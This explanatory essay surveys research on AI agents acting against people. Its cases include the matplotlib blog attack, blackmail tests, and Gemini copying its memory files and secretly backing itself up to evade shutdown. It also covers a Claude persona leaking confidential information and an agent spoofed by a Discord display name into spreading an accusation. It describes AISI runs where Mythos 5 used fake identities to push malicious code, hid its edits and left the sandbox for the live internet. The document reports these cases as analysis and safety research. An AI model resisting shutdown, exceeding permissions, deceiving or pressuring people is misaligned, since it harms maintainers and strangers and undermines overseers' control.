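Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, looked for the cause and concluded that Anthropic's safety training for Claude 4 had a gap, because it consisted mostly of chat conversations and almost none of it showed the model using tools. Adding tool definitions to the training exercises reduced the bad behaviour substantially, even though the tools were of no use for the tasks. A model that refuses to write a post like MJ Rathbun's in a chat window may therefore still write one during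 a coding job. This weakens Shambaugh's argument that the model behind MJ Rathbun must have been faulty because ChatGPT and Claude would refuse to write such a post on their websites.

Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has a perfect score on the test, meaning that it never blackmails. That is real progress, with some qualifications:

- Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 on scenarios much like the test, as it had done with Sonnet 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues write that Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero this way but still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. The models after Haiku 4.5 are better evidence, because Anthropic did not train them on such scenarios.
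- A model may behave well because it recognises the test. Willison quotes the system card for Haiku 4.5, the document Anthropic published with the model, which says that Haiku often remarked that it was being tested and that Anthropic did not trust the results to represent real situations. Lynch and colleagues report that when researchers suppressed Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of recognising a test, its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%.
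- The perfect scores are for Claude only. MJ Rathbun's operator used models from several providers.

### What newer models did in the summer of 2026

Lynch and colleagues tested 14 models from six companies in new simulations. They used Petri, a tool in which one AI model plays the people and systems around the model under test. They cited the MJ Rathbun case as a real-world warning sign and based one scenario on it.

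In that scenario, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro ran as an OpenClaw agent with an instruction to comply gracefully if its operator shut it down. The operator asked it to close its pull requests and write a farewell post. Gemini instead copied its memory files to a public blog repository and asked readers to make copies. When the operator told it to remove the backup, it deleted its public request for copies and made a secret copy elsewhere. The scenario was based on MJ Rathbun's situation but tested how the agent would respond to a shutdown, so it doesn't show whether Gemini would attack a maintainer. Lynch and colleagues also don't report how often this behavior occurred.

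In another scenario, an agent came closer to pressuring a person. Claude Opus 4.5 played Atlas, an assistant at a fictional version of Anthropic, and found evidence that the company was about to publish a misleading safety result. Managers told it to drop the matter, and the system blocked its email to outside auditors. Atlas then turned to Jenny, a junior researcher who was afraid of losing her job. It gave her evidence, told her the files might soon disappear, and helped her word a post to researchers at other companies. It also told her, "I'm not asking you to be a whistleblower," and warned her of the risks.

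Atlas pressed a hesitant human after other people had blocked its own options, but it made no threats and had a legitimate concern, so this was neither coercion nor defamation. Nothing in the scenario suggested that Atlas do this, because Lynch and colleagues had told the model playing Jenny and her coworkers never to hint at going outside the company.

The researchers could not count this kind of coaching reliably, but they did count how often a model itself sent confidential information outside the company without permission. This happened in 9 of 260 runs, or about 3.5%. Opus 4.7 had the most cases, with 3 in 20 runs. The researchers had searched for scenarios that produced failures and adjusted them against particular models, so the results can't be used to estimate the rate in ordinary use or to rank the models fairly. They do suggest that most runs end without an unauthorised disclosure,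 even in a scenario designed to provoke one.

In one run of these tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro dug up a confidential personnel file to help a user blackmail a fellow board member into voting the user's way. A human wanted the blackmail, which makes this run similar to the less likely version of the matplotlib case, in which the operator ordered the attack.

### Agents of Chaos: an accusation spread on request

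In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested real OpenClaw agents, giving each one its own virtual machine, a long-term memory, an email account and access to the chat service Discord. Over two weeks, twenty researchers tried to make the agents misbehave. The eleventh case study, carried out just after those two weeks, tested whether an agent would spread a damaging claim about a person.

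The agent, called Ash, ran on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Its owner was a researcher named Chris. The test used a weakness that the team had already found:

1. An outsider changed their Discord display name to "Chris". In a channel where Ash had already dealt with the outsider, it compared the permanent user ID and refused to obey.
2. In a new private channel, Ash had no record of the earlier exchange. It accepted the display name as proof of identity.
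3. Shapira used this method to pose as Chris and reported an emergency. She claimed that someone called "Haman Harasha" was trying to harm Chris and all Jews.
4. She told Ash to warn all its email contacts and to ask other agents to write about the man on Moltbook.

Ash sent the urgent email to its whole mailing list and to others outside it. It also tried to post on Moltbook but failed because of an unrelated suspension. Within minutes, study participants were asking Shapira about the email.

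The name is Hebrew for "Haman the wicked", the villain of the biblical Book of Esther, so the accusation probably harmed no real person. Many readers would also have recognised the claim Ash broadcast as a joke or a test. As far as the case study shows, Ash did not look for evidence that the man existed or had done anything.

Unlike an undirected attack, this one was directed by a person. Shapira invented the accusation, chose the target and ordered the distribution, while Ash supplied the wording and the contacts. Better identity checks would have stopped her, but they would not have stopped the real Chris from giving the same order. Nor would they have stopped MJ Rathbun's attack if, as is more likely than not, nobody ordered it.

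In a later case in the study, an agent came closer to judging a person without being directed to. Shapira had asked two other agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file. Doug refused and Mira agreed. Their owner then reminded them to check their email, and both posted summaries of their work in a shared channel. Without further prompting, Doug warned Mira that Shapira was "running the same pattern on both of us" and called it social engineering (manipulation to gain access). Mira accepted the warning and stopped complying with such requests from Shapira.

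Doug was largely right, since Shapira was testing them. Shapira and colleagues considered this sharing of warnings both promising and risky. The same behaviour would spread a mistaken judgment just as easily, and the person concerned might never see it, whereas Shambaugh could read what MJ Rathbun wrote about him.

However, the agents in the study refused to forge a sender's address or pass on a disguised malicious message, even after repeated attempts to persuade them. More importantly for the matplotlib case, they rarely acted on their own and tended to ask their owners for detailed instructions, even when told to work autonomously. Shapira and colleagues attributed this partly to faults in OpenClaw's timers, but they saw no change after an update on 10 February. MJ Rathbun may have differed because its operator had told it to set its own schedule and stop asking. Still, the result is evidence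 against the assumption that OpenClaw agents normally act without direction.

### Scheming in the wild: a count of public reports

Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, looked for bad behaviour outside the laboratory. They define scheming as the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what an AI system's users or developers want. They searched the social network X for posts in which users shared screenshots of, or links to, their exchanges with AI systems. Their process narrowed the posts down in stages:

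| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Posts matching the search terms, 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that a cheap language model flagged as possibly relevant | 183,420 |
| Posts that Claude Opus 4.6 scored at 5 or more out of 9 | 895 |
| Separate incidents, after merging duplicates | 698 |

The score combines how strong the evidence in a post is with how serious and strategic the behaviour looks. In a trial on 52 posts, Claude's scores agreed with those of two human experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. Most of the 698 incidents scored 5. Only the matplotlib case scored 8, and none scored 9.

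The paper calls the case "strategic misalignment", which means taking several steps towards an aim that conflicts with the user's intentions or a company's policy. Despite its title, the paper doesn't class the case as scheming, because scheming is covert and MJ Rathbun attacked Shambaugh openly, linking to the post from its own account.

The score overstates the evidence for that label. Shaffer Shane and colleagues rely on Shambaugh's account and on the operator's release of SOUL.md, which contained no order to attack anyone. They conclude that the agent acted against its deployer's intentions, but the only evidence of those intentions is the anonymous operator's statement. They also write that the agent threatened to harm important infrastructure, although the rejected change would at most have changed matplotlib's speed slightly. The AI Incident Database's entry on MJ Rathbun also lists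 matplotlib's users among those harmed, but the code never reached them.

Monthly incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, nearly five times as many. Posts flagged as possibly relevant rose only 1.7 times, so growing interest in the subject doesn't easily explain the whole increase. But during those months several companies released more capable agents, OpenClaw came out, and many more people began using such software. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that wider use or a change in what people report could account for the rise. Nobody knows how many interactions occurred without incident, so the incident rate can't be calculated.

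Public posts also overrepresent certain kinds of incident. People on X who post about AI agents are often programmers, and they share what they find dramatic. Employees may have to keep quiet about what happened at work. Shaffer Shane and colleagues criticise incident databases for depending on newsworthy stories, yet they gave their own highest score to a case that newspapers had already covered. If an agent had attacked someone without a blog or a well-known project, nobody might have posted about it.

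The matplotlib case is the only example in the paper in which an agent publicly attacked a named person. The others mostly involve agents that deleted files, ignored orders to stop or invented results. The paper therefore supports the view that agents often act against their users' wishes, but adds little evidence that they often attack outsiders.

### AISI's runs of July 2026

The closest parallel to the matplotlib case happened by accident during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models for dangerous abilities, including hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which agents had to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network, for example by finding a protected piece of data. In 10 of the runs, agents temporarily stopped working on the simulated network and took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

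In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to press a maintainer to approve its pull request. When someone challenged the request in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under another identity. The maintainer refused the code. The agent also sent files and messages to real people to try to get them or their AI coding tools to run malicious code.

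The test conditions made this easier. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the model companies' filters against hacking, and it had not told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it could solve the task only by going outside its limits. But AISI found the same kind of behaviour in runs where the agent had all the instructions it needed, so the mistake does not fully explain it.

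| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

On these figures, about one in five Mythos 5 runs went wrong, but the runs were not independent. One agent left messages on GitHub offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, and instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents found and used. Most of the 17 actions were part of one sustained effort. One bad run may therefore have led to several others, and AISI says it can't yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

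The AISI agent and MJ Rathbun each researched a maintainer and pressured them to get a pull request accepted. The AISI agent was more deceptive, and its code was harmful. MJ Rathbun offered a harmless change but attacked the maintainer's reputation under its own name. AISI does not report that its agent defamed anyone.

The AISI case is more informative about autonomy because AISI's staff could read records of what the agents had received and done. They found that nobody had instructed the agent to deceive people. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls such conduct "genie behavior", after the genie who grants a wish in a way the wisher never wanted. The AISI case makes it more believable that MJ Rathbun also acted without an order, but it doesn't prove this, and the models and instructions were different.

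The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, but AISI didn't notice them until 28 July, when its security monitoring flagged traffic through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI then stopped every run within an hour. Since a professional testing body took up to three days to notice that its agents were approaching strangers, it is less surprising that a hobbyist with no monitoring missed a blog post.

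Other agents may have attacked maintainers or reviewers without anyone recording it. Matias later asked whether anybody was collecting examples of agents used for harassment, which suggests that there was no well-known place to report them.

### The objection that the agent was only playing a character

Some people dismissed the fuss over OpenClaw by saying that its agents are merely computers playing characters. A language model continues text, and if the text describes a gatekeeper insulting a proud programmer, an angry essay is likely to follow. On this view, MJ Rathbun held no grudge and wanted nothing, so it is wrong to speak of retaliation.

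Shambaugh replied that this is "true but irrelevant". If a man breaks into a house, he wrote, the owner doesn't care whether he is a career criminal or "just someone trying out the lifestyle". He is right about the harm. People who searched for Shambaugh's name would find the same accusations whatever produced them, and AISI's maintainer had to deal with the same malicious code.

Unlike a man trying out burglary, who knows that the house is real, a model may treat a real person as part of a story or a test. AISI could not establish how far its agent believed it was in a fictional scenario, and Willison quotes its technical report as saying that it is uncertain how far the model recognised its targets as real people. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found the same confusion in ordinary use, where Gemini sometimes mistook a real user's request for a test and adjusted its answers accordingly. A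 closer comparison would be an actor who fires a loaded gun believing it is a prop, because that belief makes an accident more likely and does not protect the victim.

The objection may also explain the blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude 4 took the prompt for the opening of a dramatic story and acted as an AI in such a story would. heise's *Anthropic finds answer* quotes Anthropic as blaming "internet text portraying AI as evil and self-preserving". Two experiments support this account. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. In the other experiment, a model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19% after Kutasov and colleagues trained it on documents about Claude's principles and stories about well-behaved AIs.

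If role-play causes the behaviour, an operator who gives an agent a new name and a combative personality may make it act less like the character that the model company trained to behave well. MJ Rathbun had both, but nobody has tested whether its name or SOUL.md had this effect. The experiments with names used one Claude model, which may not have been involved in the attack.

### Goals, persona, access and review

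The cases differ in who wanted the harm and in what stood in its way.

| Case | The agent's task | Did a human ask for the harmful act? | What limited the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| MJ Rathbun | Submit code fixes and blog about them | Probably not | Nothing before publication |
| Blackmail tests | Pursue a goal despite a planned shutdown | No | The people were fictional |
| Ash | Assist its owner | Yes, someone posing as the owner | A suspension blocked the Moltbook post, but the emails went out |
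| AISI's Mythos 5 agent | Solve a cybersecurity challenge | No | A maintainer refused the code |

In three of the four cases, a person or a planned decision blocked the agent's task, and the agent acted against the person involved. AISI names persistence as a main cause. The agent kept looking for ways around the obstacle, and some of the ways it found involved deceiving people. Ash faced no such obstacle. It spread an accusation because it believed its owner had told it to, so obedience alone can lead an agent to act against someone.

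A combative persona seems to make trouble more likely, and the experiment with names supports this. But such a persona doesn't seem to be necessary, since AISI's list of causes includes the hard task and the open internet but no aggressive character. A polite SOUL.md may therefore reduce the risk, but operators can't rely on it.

An agent's access determines how far the harm spreads. Ash could contact everyone in its address book, and MJ Rathbun could publish on the public web. After the incident, AISI decided to restrict its agents' internet access and watch the runs as they happen, on the principle that containment should not depend on a model staying within its limits.

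Code review made the clearest difference, because both MJ Rathbun and the Mythos 5 agent needed a maintainer to accept their code, and in both cases the maintainer rejected it. AISI admits that review only narrowly succeeded and that it depended on human vigilance. Nobody had to approve what the agents wrote about people or sent to them.
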